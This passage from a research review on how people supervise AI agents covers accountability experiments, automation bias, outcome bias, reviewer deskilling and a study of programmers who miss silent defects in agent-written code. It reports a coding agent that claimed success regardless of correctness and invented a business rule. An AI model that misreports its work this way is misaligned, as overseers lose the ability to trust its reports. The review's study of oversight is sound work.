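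Process accountability did improve how well people shared what they knew. Readers were more likely to revise their forecasts after reading explanations from the process and hybrid groups, and 85% of revisions across the tournament were improvements. The process group's explanations were more persuasive but did not give better advice, since a revision helped by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation.

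(The tournament also had a group with no accountability, which scored 0.411 against 0.282 for its outcome-accountable comparison group. Chang and colleagues warn that they did not assign people to that group at random.)

### Pooling the experiments

Sharon and colleagues combined nine experiments from seven papers, with 1,080 participants by their count. They found no significant overall difference between process and outcome accountability. The standardised difference was −0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.21 to 0.03), with negative numbers favouring outcome accountability.

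Outcome accountability did better in the six experiments with complex tasks (−0.48, interval −0.62 to −0.33), while process accountability did better by a wide margin in the three with simple tasks (0.96, interval 0.72 to 1.20). This suggests that the better form of accountability depends on how complex the task is, which agrees with Eisenhardt's theory that managers watch behaviour when they can specify the steps and measure outcomes when they can't.

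The evidence for this split is rather weak, though. Two doctoral candidates in nursing rated the complexity of each task, and they gave the lowest possible score to thinking up ideas for a new product. They rated the easyphone task as highly complex, whereas the 2011 paper divides tasks by whether the cues interact. The results also vary widely within each group. I², an estimate of how much of the variation between studies is not due to chance, was 92% for complex tasks and 84% for simple ones. And the table of studies appears to contain at least one error, since it lists the same sample sizes for a repeat of a small computer simulation as for the forecasting tournament. The split is best treated as a hypothesis that fits the theory, and a manager shouldn't rely on the size of either effect.

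### What staff infer from the way they are judged

Patil and colleagues offer another reason why process accountability did so well in early experiments. Researchers usually told process-accountable participants that they would be interviewed about how they had made their decisions, whereas many outcome-accountable participants received only a bonus for good answers. Participants who expected an interview may have felt that the researcher valued their thinking, so part of the benefit could have come from feeling respected.

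The wording of a request may have a similar effect. "Justify your views" sounds accusatory, while "help us to understand why you see things as you do" sounds curious. Process accountability can also come across as contempt if staff conclude that their manager watches each step because she thinks they are incapable. Patil and colleagues cite studies in which close monitoring of this kind made people less creative and less trustworthy.

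The experiments also differed from offices in that participants usually didn't know what their interviewer would count as a good method, so they had reason to think broadly and even-handedly. Employees normally know which method their employer approves of. They can use it whether or not it works, and defend a bad result by saying they followed the approved method.

Whether managers prefer process or outcome accountability seems to depend partly on whom they distrust. In a field study that the chapter describes, people who suspected that workers would take advantage when unwatched tended to favour outcome accountability, because they thought it was harder to fake. American liberals leaned towards strict outcome accountability for companies implementing equal-opportunity rules, while conservatives leaned towards it for public-school teachers. When participants learned that teachers had tampered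 with test scores under an outcome system, liberals mostly blamed the system and conservatives mostly blamed the teachers.

Patil and colleagues expect process accountability to give managers control but risk blind conformity, and outcome accountability to encourage new methods but risk people gaming the numbers. They recommend some hybrid of the two. For example, an investment firm could cap the risks its staff may take and reward returns within those limits. They also warn that people with competing goals often pursue one and neglect the other. The hybrid forecasters in the later tournament showed little sign of this, though evidence from one 50/50 scheme on one kind of task isn't conclusive.

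### Outcome bias

It also matters whether evaluators can judge results fairly. Baron and Hershey (1988) found in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* that they often don't. The researchers gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead.

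When the students read that the operation had succeeded, they rated the physician's decision to operate an average of 0.85 on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). When they read that the man had died, they rated the same decision −0.05. The physician had the same information in both versions. This is outcome bias, which means letting the result affect one's judgement of a decision when it adds no relevant information. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said it shouldn't, but those seven still showed the bias.

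The students may have assumed that the surgeon had missed some warning sign. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey also asked about gambles. In one case, a man turns down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of winning $300. A fair roulette wheel decides the result, so he has no way to predict it. Students rated his choice at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) replicated the finding in a much larger sample. It repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a large difference (d = 1.10). Unlike the original students, most of them thought the outcome should count, but the bias also appeared among the 44 who said it shouldn't (d = 0.64). *Replication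 of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* tested a related effect, whether chance outcomes change how ethical a decision seems, and failed to confirm the original result on its main test.

*The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Maksymov and Schaefer, 2019) found that evaluators rewarded audit staff whose scepticism uncovered a misstatement and penalised those whose equally appropriate scepticism found nothing. The researchers tried to reduce this effect but failed. An auditor who works under such evaluators has a reason to stop investigating.

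Judging by results is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are useful evidence when the evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, or when a run of similar decisions reveals the odds. But a single result is weak evidence when luck plays a large part. Suppose one buyer's decisions work out 60% of the time and another's work out 50% of the time. If each makes one decision, the better buyer comes out ahead only 30% of the time, the worse buyer comes out ahead 20% of the time, and they tie the other 50%. After 100 independent decisions each, the better buyer will be ahead about 91% of the time.

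This is the main argument for reviewing process when luck plays a large part. The forecasters answered enough questions for much of their luck to average out, but a manager who chooses one development partner every few years will never have that many results to judge by. If the partner's factory floods, she can learn more by asking whether anyone checked the flood risk than by adding up the loss.

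A supervisor who sees the process can still be biased by the result. Baron and Hershey's students had all the relevant facts about the decision and still rated it lower when it turned out badly. It would make sense for her to judge the reasoning before she learns the result, or to ask someone who doesn't know it. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and co-authors in which drawing attention to the decision-makers' intentions before the evaluation reduced the bias.

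### What carries over to AI agents

Accountability changes how people perform when they expect it beforehand. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, Tetlock and Kim (1987) asked participants to read people's answers to a personality test and predict how those people would behave. Participants who knew before reading the answers that they would have to justify their predictions made more accurate ones, with more appropriate confidence. Those who found out only after reading the answers did no better than participants who never had to justify anything. The benefit seems to come from taking in the evidence more carefully, which a person can't do after the fact.

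Telling an AI agent that somebody will examine its reasoning may change what it writes, as other changes to its instructions can. But experiments on students who expect an interview give no reason to predict that its work will improve, because an agent has no career to protect or interview to dread.

The findings apply more directly to the reviewer because she is a person. If her manager wants her to justify how she checked a report, he should tell her before she opens it. De Langhe's evidence suggests that asking for this justification is more likely to help her check whether an invoice adds up than recognise a dangerous combination of facts. The manager should also give her as much credit for a careful check that finds nothing as for one that finds an error. Separate experiments are needed to test whether accountability makes reviewers catch more of a machine's mistakes.

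The accountability experiments don't test whether process review raises the detection rate. The researchers changed what workers expected and measured the workers' own accuracy. They didn't compare supervisors who saw the reasoning with supervisors who saw only the answer. Chang's raters came closest, since they read other people's explanations, but they were deciding whether to revise their own forecasts. Their revisions don't show whether they could identify the explanations that led to a wrong forecast.

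## Why reviewers miss errors: automation bias and shifted responsibility

A conscientious reviewer can approve a report that contradicts evidence open on her screen. Psychologists studied this kind of failure long before AI agents existed, mostly in people who monitor cockpit instruments and process-control equipment.

Automation bias usually starts with a system that works well. Its user comes to expect correct results and has other things to do, so she looks less often at the information she could check them against. As long as the system is right, this does no harm and gives her no sign that she is checking too little. Then the system fails, and she makes one of two kinds of error.

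Reviewers make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, an AI agent's supplier report doesn't mention an expired safety certificate, and the purchasing manager doesn't notice. Reviewers make an error of commission when they follow the system's wrong advice even though better evidence is available. The manager would make this error if the report listed the certificate as valid and she approved the supplier with the expired document attached to the report.

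In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that announced events they needed to respond to. The researchers told these students that the gauges were completely reliable but the aid was not. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid and had to read the gauges themselves. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time.

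### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers call this behaviour complacency or automation bias, and Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) explains how the two relate. Complacency, a term from research on monitoring, occurs when people have several tasks at once and the ones they do by hand take attention away from the automated one. Automation bias, a term from research on decision aids, leads to errors of both omission and commission when the aid is imperfect.

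Earlier researchers had mostly treated automation complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. They found both in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and training, instructions and working in a team did not prevent automation bias.

People can also look at information without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey describe people who called up readings that contradicted an automated aid's advice but followed the advice anyway, as if the readings hadn't registered. So a manager who opens an AI agent's action log may still not notice that the price list is missing from it.

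Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared the two problems directly in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. Participants in a process-control simulation used a decision aid that worked perfectly for several trials and then failed. For one group it gave no advice, which tested complacency, and for another it gave wrong advice, which tested automation bias. Both failures hurt performance, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. If this applies to AI agents, an agent that stops and reports a missing price list will cause less trouble than one that guesses the prices.

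### Steady and varying reliability

The classic study of complacency is *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). Forty people took part in its two experiments, which used a simulated flight. In the first, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They had to step in when the system missed one.

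The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either 87.5% or about 56%, and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for others. Participants using the system with constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for those using the system with varying reliability. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

In the second experiment, participants only watched the gauges. They detected failures efficiently whether or not reliability varied. This suggests that the first group missed so many because they had to divide their attention between the gauges, steering and fuel. Someone who supervises three AI agents while answering email is in a similar position.

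An AI agent's reliability varies from task to task, but this won't necessarily keep its supervisor alert, because the reliability can look constant. Participants in the 1993 study could see a failure on the gauges if they looked, but a supervisor often can't see that an agent did worse on Tuesday's report than on Monday's, because both look finished.

### When checking less is rational

A missed failure doesn't prove complacency. The engineering psychologist Neville Moray argued that even a person who checks each instrument as often as she should will miss some failures, because she can't look everywhere at once. To prove complacency, researchers have to show that she checked less often than she should have.

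In Huang and colleagues' model of delegation in AI-assisted work, rational workers weigh the downsides for themselves, which may differ from those for their employer. As a result, some check too little, and the quality of their work falls even when AI makes success on the basic task more likely.

For example, suppose an AI agent's reports are wrong 1% of the time, a check that finds every error takes $3 of a reviewer's time, and a missed error costs the company $1,000. Each check prevents an average loss of $10, so the company is better off if she checks every report. But suppose a missed error costs the reviewer only the equivalent of $50 in embarrassment and extra work. A check then saves her an average of 50 cents and takes $3 of her time, so she skips it.

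The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the reviewer's attention is drifting, giving her fewer simultaneous tasks may help. If she is sensibly checking less because the checks take more effort than they are worth to her, the company has to make them easier or give her more reason to care about the errors.

### Doctors with flawed advice

Most of the older experiments used gauges and alarms, but people also follow wrong advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician worked through six written cases with diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed.

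The researchers gave one group of physicians six correct recommendations and planted errors in three of the other group's six. Physicians in both groups could ignore the advice. Those with correct advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with partly flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points.

This is clear evidence that fluent wrong answers can mislead trained professionals. It doesn't show that the physicians would have done better without AI, because the trial had no group working without it. Some of the gap may be due to the correct recommendations helping the first group. The errors were also deliberate, so the trial doesn't measure how often a doctor would encounter one in practice.

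### Accountability for accuracy

The experiments on process and outcome accountability measured how well people did their own work. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability also helps people catch a machine's errors. Students performed a simulated flight task. The researchers told some groups that they would have to justify different parts of their performance, and gave another group no such instruction.

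Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Holding students accountable for response speed or steering didn't reduce these errors. A company that counts how many reports its reviewers clear each day is holding them accountable for speed, and shouldn't expect them to find more errors as a result.

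The researchers attributed omissions to lapses in vigilance, and commissions partly to people failing to consider other information and partly to people believing that the aid's judgement was better than their own. A reminder to pay attention may therefore do more to prevent omissions than commissions.

Employers may not be able to make experienced staff check automation more carefully by telling them they are accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this with professional pilots in *Automation Bias* (1998), and it made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, and it may just mean that careful pilots feel responsible. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared,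 so a reviewer's own account of what she checked isn't fully reliable evidence.

### Calling an AI agent an employee

Some companies may be unintentionally weakening their reviewers' sense of responsibility by giving AI agents names, job titles and places on the organisation chart. Emma Wiles, a business professor at Boston University, and researchers from the Boston Consulting Group tested how this affects review. Their paper, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, appeared in July 2026, according to the Human Resources Director article *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*.

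The team recruited 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass reports that 31% of them already described AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on its charts. Each participant had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with errors in them, such as job descriptions or budgets. The researchers randomly told them that the author was one of three:

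- an AI tool;
- a human employee called Alex;
- an AI employee called ALEX-3.

The documents and errors were the same in every group. Bedard (2026) explains in the trial's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, that the researchers also varied the order of the documents so that no document always came last, when people were tired or short of time. She expected to analyse about 790 participants, and the team had 813 usable responses.

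Across the whole sample, the differences between the three groups were small and not statistically significant, but the label mattered among managers whose companies already had AI agents on the organisation chart. According to *Human Resources Director*, those who thought an AI employee had written the documents found about 16% fewer errors than those who thought an AI tool had (for example, 21 errors instead of 25). PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* reports that this first group also made 44% more requests for further review.

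According to Wiles, the label changes who seems responsible. She told Human Resources Director that people who make a mistake in a spreadsheet see the mistake as their own, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to think Steve had made it. One manager told the researchers that people at their organisation ask why "Kevin", their AI agent, got something wrong. The extra requests for review fit this explanation better than simple overtrust, since a manager who was confident in the work would have less reason to ask for another opinion. Matthew Kropp, one of the BCG researchers, described it to Fortune (2026) as "passing the buck".

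The researchers found that managers who treat an AI agent as a subordinate do not supervise it like one. In a passage quoted with O'Donnell's article *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026), they describe AI employees as "treated as delegated producers rather than tools, but not monitored like human subordinates."

The subgroup result is provisional. If 23% of the 813 participants came from companies with AI agents on the chart, that is about 187 people, or roughly 62 for each label. Researchers who look at enough small groups will find a large difference in one of them by luck, and the best protection is to name the group in advance. The public part of the registration doesn't mention organisation charts. The researchers balanced the groups by profession, frequency of review and use of AI at work, according to the registration, but the detailed analysis plan is not public.

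It is also unclear why the effect appeared only in these companies. Managers may learn from the chart to treat an AI agent's work as someone else's responsibility. Or companies that put AI agents on the chart may differ in other ways, such as being more enthusiastic about AI. The experiment randomly assigned the label each manager in the subgroup saw, but not whether their company used such a chart. It also can't show which part of the label matters, because ALEX-3 had a name, the status of an employee and a place under the participant's supervision, while the AI tool had none of these.

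Some public accounts make the effect seem stronger. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises an article by members of the team, reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when the researchers presented AI as an employee. It adds that managers assigned 9 percentage points less accountability to individuals and 8 points more to the AI. It does not limit any of these figures to companies with AI agents on the chart. The difference across the whole sample was not significant, so the 18% shouldn't be taken as the effect on managers in general.

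A company loses little by avoiding the label, because humanising AI did not meaningfully increase people's intention to adopt it, according to a summary by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues. Wiles recommends that every AI agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes. The trial didn't test this rule, but the rule is consistent with the finding that students held accountable for accuracy made fewer errors.

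A second reviewer may not make up for a weak first review, because they may assume the first reviewer checked the details. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found automation bias in teams too. Demand for second reviews also depends heavily on who pays for them. Krass reports that 98% of a control group asked for an additional review when it was free, but only 45% did when told it would be costly.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

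If the system's answer draws attention away from the evidence, one solution is to delay it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people online. Participants chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates while keeping a similar flavour. A simulated AI, which was sometimes wrong, made suggestions.

The researchers compared three designs they called cognitive forcing functions with ordinary displays, which showed the AI system's suggestion and an explanation. In the first design, participants made their own choice before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second, they had to click to see the suggestion, and in the third, they had to wait for it.

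Together, the forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with the ordinary displays, although participants still accepted some wrong suggestions. The designs worked better for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that chooses its review software by asking staff which version they like best may well reject the version that would help them catch the most errors.

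Among professionals, the benefit of deciding first is less clear. Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 clinicians to different ways of working through diagnostic cases. Those who saw a language model's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own opinion first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Clinicians with ordinary reference sources scored 75%, and the AI system alone scored 90%. In both AI groups, however, the system also summarized where it and the clinician disagreed, which may have prompted clinicians to reconsider regardless of the order. And because the AI was right so often, clinicians had fewer chances to benefit from resisting it than they would in an experiment with many planted errors.

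Deciding first is also impractical for long pieces of work. A reviewer wouldn't write her own 30-page supplier report to check one from an AI agent. She could write down part of the answer beforehand, such as the price range she expects and two facts that would rule out a supplier, and then look for those in the report. Studies of single decisions don't show whether this partial version works.

Research on monitoring suggests two other measures. One is to hand the task back to the person from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this as a well-established way of preventing complacency and explains it with a computer model of how people learn to rely on automation. The other is to let people experience failures during training. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 participants used an aid to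 diagnose faults in a simulated plant. Those who had met occasional failures in training checked more of the relevant information afterwards, though the training didn't remove the risk completely. General warnings may do so little because, unlike failures in training, they don't show people what a mistake looks like or what can happen if they miss it.

### Losing the skill to review

The longer people rely on a system, the less able they may be to check it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined industrial plants where computers handled routine control. Designers had left operators with the jobs they couldn't automate, including monitoring the computer and taking over when it failed. But operators keep their skills by using them, and in an automated plant they had little chance to practice for the unusual situations that require the most skill, which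 were the ones where they would have to step in.

Bainbridge thought that the first generation of automated plants relied on skills operators had learned by running plants manually, and that later operators would not have that experience. A purchasing department may face the same problem. A manager who compared suppliers by hand for ten years knows which prices look wrong, but a new colleague who has only read AI agents' reports may not.

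She also pointed out that if an organisation uses a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't verify each decision by making it again, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. To counter the loss of skill, she suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or, where that isn't possible, practise on a simulator.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to AI agents. It claims that oversight "degrades the overseer", because people who delegate their work have fewer chances to look for evidence, compare views or build knowledge. Beginners may never learn the skills they need for review. Experts have trouble too, especially when a task is slightly outside their field, as when an experienced developer has an agent write code in a language they don't know.

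An AI agent also gives its user far more to check than a pressure gauge does, including plans, tool calls and pages of reasoning, and she must follow it all while pursuing her own goal. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people cope by taking shortcuts. They assume that the agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests, and they stop reading approval prompts closely. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that, because developers train models partly on people's reactions, approving flawed work could lead developers to train models that produce more of it.

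This is a position paper, and some of the research it draws on examines how people think while using AI rather than what they can still do without it. For instance, the paper cites early evidence that people show less brain connectivity when they write essays with language models. This could reflect lost ability, but it could also mean that the assisted task is easier.

More direct evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. It looked only at examinations that doctors carried out without the system. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before the centres introduced the system and in 22.4% afterwards.

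The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the decline. It also measured how well doctors did the task themselves, which is a somewhat different skill from reviewing someone else's work. Still, a doctor who has become worse at spotting growths will probably be worse at noticing when the AI system has missed one.

Mitchell and colleagues want software developers to build in pauses and help users regain their understanding of what an AI agent has been doing. They want employers to rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and preserve their professional skills. Of these ideas, regular work without AI seems the best supported, since returning tasks to people also reduced complacency in monitoring experiments. However, the company gives up some of the time it bought the AI agent to save.

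### Whether people and AI do better together

Given these problems, adding a person to an AI system may not improve the result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. Its main result depends on a particular comparison, though people often cite the paper as evidence that humans and AI work badly together.

Across the experiments, the human–AI combination did worse on average than the better performer of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07, where g is a standardised difference much like d). It did considerably better than people working alone (g = 0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.74).

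Both results can be true of the same team. Suppose a reviewer working alone gets 70% of cases right, an AI system alone gets 80%, and the two together get 76%. The team is six percentage points more accurate than the reviewer alone, but four points less accurate than the AI system alone. The six-point gain matters to a hospital that must have a doctor make the final decision, while the four-point loss matters to a company that is thinking of removing the reviewer.

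The outcome also depended on whether people or the AI system performed better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but tended to do worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was better (g = −0.54). One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI system is wrong, while people who are worse at it accept some wrong answers and overrule some right ones. Results were worse for decisions than for tasks that involved creating something, though these made up only about a tenth of the comparisons.

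These experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, before AI agents were in common use, and most of them tested people who received advice on separate decisions. They didn't test whether someone can find a wrong price in a finished report, or whether reading an action log would help. They suggest that a supervisor who is worse at a task than her AI agent may make the results less accurate if she rejudges every answer herself. She can add more where she knows something the agent doesn't, such as that the cheapest supplier is about to lose its factory lease.

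## Reviewing only the finished work

Output review is usually the easiest kind to organise, because the reviewer needs no log or plan and doesn't have to understand how the AI agent works. It is enough for some jobs, but in others it misses errors even when the reviewer resists automation bias and reads every line, because the finished work doesn't contain the evidence that would expose them.

### When output review is enough

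Suppose the purchasing manager asks an AI agent to fit 40 crates into a shipping container. The agent returns a loading plan, and a short program can confirm that every crate appears once, no two overlap and all fit inside the walls. If the plan passes, it is good, whether the agent found it by careful search or by luck.

Reviewing only the output is enough here because the manager can test the result directly, any error shows up in the test, and she doesn't care how the agent did the work. Checking whether the plan is right also takes much less time and effort than producing it.

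Mathematics supplies the purest examples. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that do research, point to proof assistants such as Lean, which are programs that check every step of a formal proof. A proof that passes is valid no matter what wrote it. AlphaTensor, a system that looks for faster ways to multiply matrices, likewise accepts only candidates that are algebraically valid. (A proof assistant still leaves the reader to make sure that the theorem it checked is the one she wanted.)

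Reviewing only the finished work requires a sound test of that work. Ding and colleagues cite A-Lab, an automated laboratory that synthesised dozens of inorganic compounds. Later scrutiny showed that its success depended on the reliability of the measurements used to identify them. The paper on ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, reports that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

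Where no such test exists, a reader may have to repeat the work to check it, and often can't. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the execution traces or random seeds (the starting values for a program's random choices) needed to reproduce a run.

An agent's code can also run without errors and still produce the wrong business result. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes a coding agent working on business tasks. When it used a wrong field name or sent malformed data, the software raised an error. When it invented a rule that damaged LED boards must go in the fridge and wrote working code around it, the software raised no error. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not its solution was right, and the researchers saw the wrong outcomes only when they ran a separate program that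 checked the business result. A manager who accepts such work because the code ran has not checked that result.

### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

Programming should suit output review, since a reviewer can run the finished product as well as read it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) used programming to measure how often people find silent defects. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI systems. Several said they had noticed they weren't checking properly only after something went wrong. One recalled an AI system citing an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it".

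The main experiment had 36 participants aged 19 to 35, all of whom knew at least basic Python. Each worked through six short tasks in which a coding agent wrote one function. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could submit it. They couldn't see what the checks tested, but were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

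The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, and one with a visible defect that failed them and came with a comment explaining what was wrong. The researchers varied the order between participants. After the first round, they showed all participants how their three solutions had actually performed.

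Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to resolve the defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for resolved defects and 4.12 for unresolved ones, so these reviewers' confidence would have given a manager very little indication of whether they had fixed the defect.

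The defects differed greatly in how easy they were to catch:

| What the function had to do | What the faulty code did | Input that exposes the defect | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out members' bills | Ignored refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags in the final step | The same tag in upper and lower case | 6 of 12 |
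| Order a waiting list | Kept a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 |
| Report each machine's status | Kept the first listed reading instead of the latest | Readings out of time order | 4 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped members from every class after their first | One member in two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Merge overlapping class times | Merged classes that only touched | One class ending as the next begins | 1 of 12 |

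Each faulty function gives the right answer for many inputs. If f is the correct function and g the faulty one, running the code on an input x exposes the defect only when

f(x) ≠ g(x).

In the billing example, the correct calculation, f, subtracts refunds from charges, while the faulty code, g, only adds up the charges. A member with a $60 charge and no refund owes $60 under both, so a reviewer could check a hundred such members without finding the error. A member with a $60 charge and a $60 refund should owe nothing, but the faulty code bills her $60. To find the error, the reviewer has to think of testing that case or spot the mistake in the code.

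### How the reviews failed

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in each of the 71 cases. Few of them simply trusted the automatic checks.

| How the review ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
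| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

Participants did some checking beyond what the task required in 65 of the 71 cases. They resolved 26 of the 35 cases in which they had an output that exposed the defect, but only 2 of the other 36. The main problem was therefore deciding what to check, and telling reviewers to check more would not solve it. One participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capitalization, tested it and found that the code failed. Another copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle the edge cases, which left the agent to decide what might go wrong.

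Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they didn't. Part of the difference is probably repair time, so five more minutes might not have made a failed review succeed. Participants also spent more of the time not typing when they resolved the defect (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who tracked keystrokes to identify careful reviewers might well pick the wrong people. Gaze and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish good reviews from bad ones.

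Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative than their confidence, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. But they gave these ratings after finishing, and finding a bug may make people feel more thorough.

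### Programming skill and visible failures

Self-rated beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents had no detectable relationship with success. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, so the percentages are imprecise, but the direction makes sense. A programmer who has written billing code has probably had to handle refunds, while someone who has delegated a lot of billing code may not have. This is a reason for a company to choose a reviewer who knows the work over one who uses AI agents most.

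Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterwards. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when they had reviewed one correct piece of work in between. The researchers suggest that a single success may be enough to restore trust.

The researchers call this evidence suggestive, and the 11 cases came from only six people. Participants who encountered the silent defect before the visible one in each round resolved 39% of the silent defects. If a visible failure sharpened people's attention and the effect then wore off, their success rate should have fallen back to about that level, not to 9%. The 9% may be partly due to chance, even though the difference survived an adjustment for task difficulty. The 39% isn't a clean baseline either, because everyone had already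 seen a visible failure by the second round.

Success with silent defects rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks exposed the defect more often (57% of cases, up from 42%). Seeing the true results of their earlier work may have taught them where to look. Practice with the tasks could also explain the improvement. One participant said the results made them suspect "a trap in the questions", which suggests they had partly learned what to expect from an experiment.

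The overall 39% isn't an estimate of how many defects programmers find at work. The researchers planted the defects in short, self-contained functions, and a third of the tasks had a silent defect. Success ranged from 8% to 75% across the six tasks, so a different choice of defects would have changed the average. Real projects are larger, which should make errors harder to find, but reviewers may try harder when a mistake has consequences. One participant said these tasks felt low stakes and didn't seem worth the effort.

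### One symptom, several causes

A reviewer may have to get errors fixed as well as notice them. In *The Observability Gap*, Wang and Wang (2026) studied a coding agent that received feedback from a person who saw its results but never its code. The agent wrote programs for Blender, a 3D graphics package, to create a scene with a central house, two or three trees and one or two cars. A run succeeded if all the objects were present, stood on the ground, had plausible sizes and didn't collide.

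Wang and Wang compared three levels of instruction, from general goals to named algorithms, with ten runs for each. None of the 30 runs produced a fully successful scene. The agent regularly got the right objects, sizes and contact with the ground, but it failed on collisions every time.

The person's comments were accurate, but acting on them led the agent back to its first error. In one sequence, the agent had instructions to check for collisions with every object in the scene, and it included the ground. Trees and cars stand on the ground, so every position it tried counted as a collision, and the search timed out before it had placed them. The person reported that the trees and cars were missing. The agent reorganised its code and placed them, but it left the house out of the collision checks, so objects overlapped. When the person reported the overlap, the agent put everything back into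 the checks, and the search timed out again.

Wang and Wang attribute this to a many-to-one relationship between what happens inside the program and what appears on the screen. A supplier report can have the same problem. Suppose the total for one supplier is too high, and the manager knows of three equally likely causes: an old price list, a wrong exchange rate or a delivery charge that the AI agent counted twice. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each cause after she sees the symptom is

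P(cause | symptom) = P(symptom | cause) × P(cause) / P(symptom).

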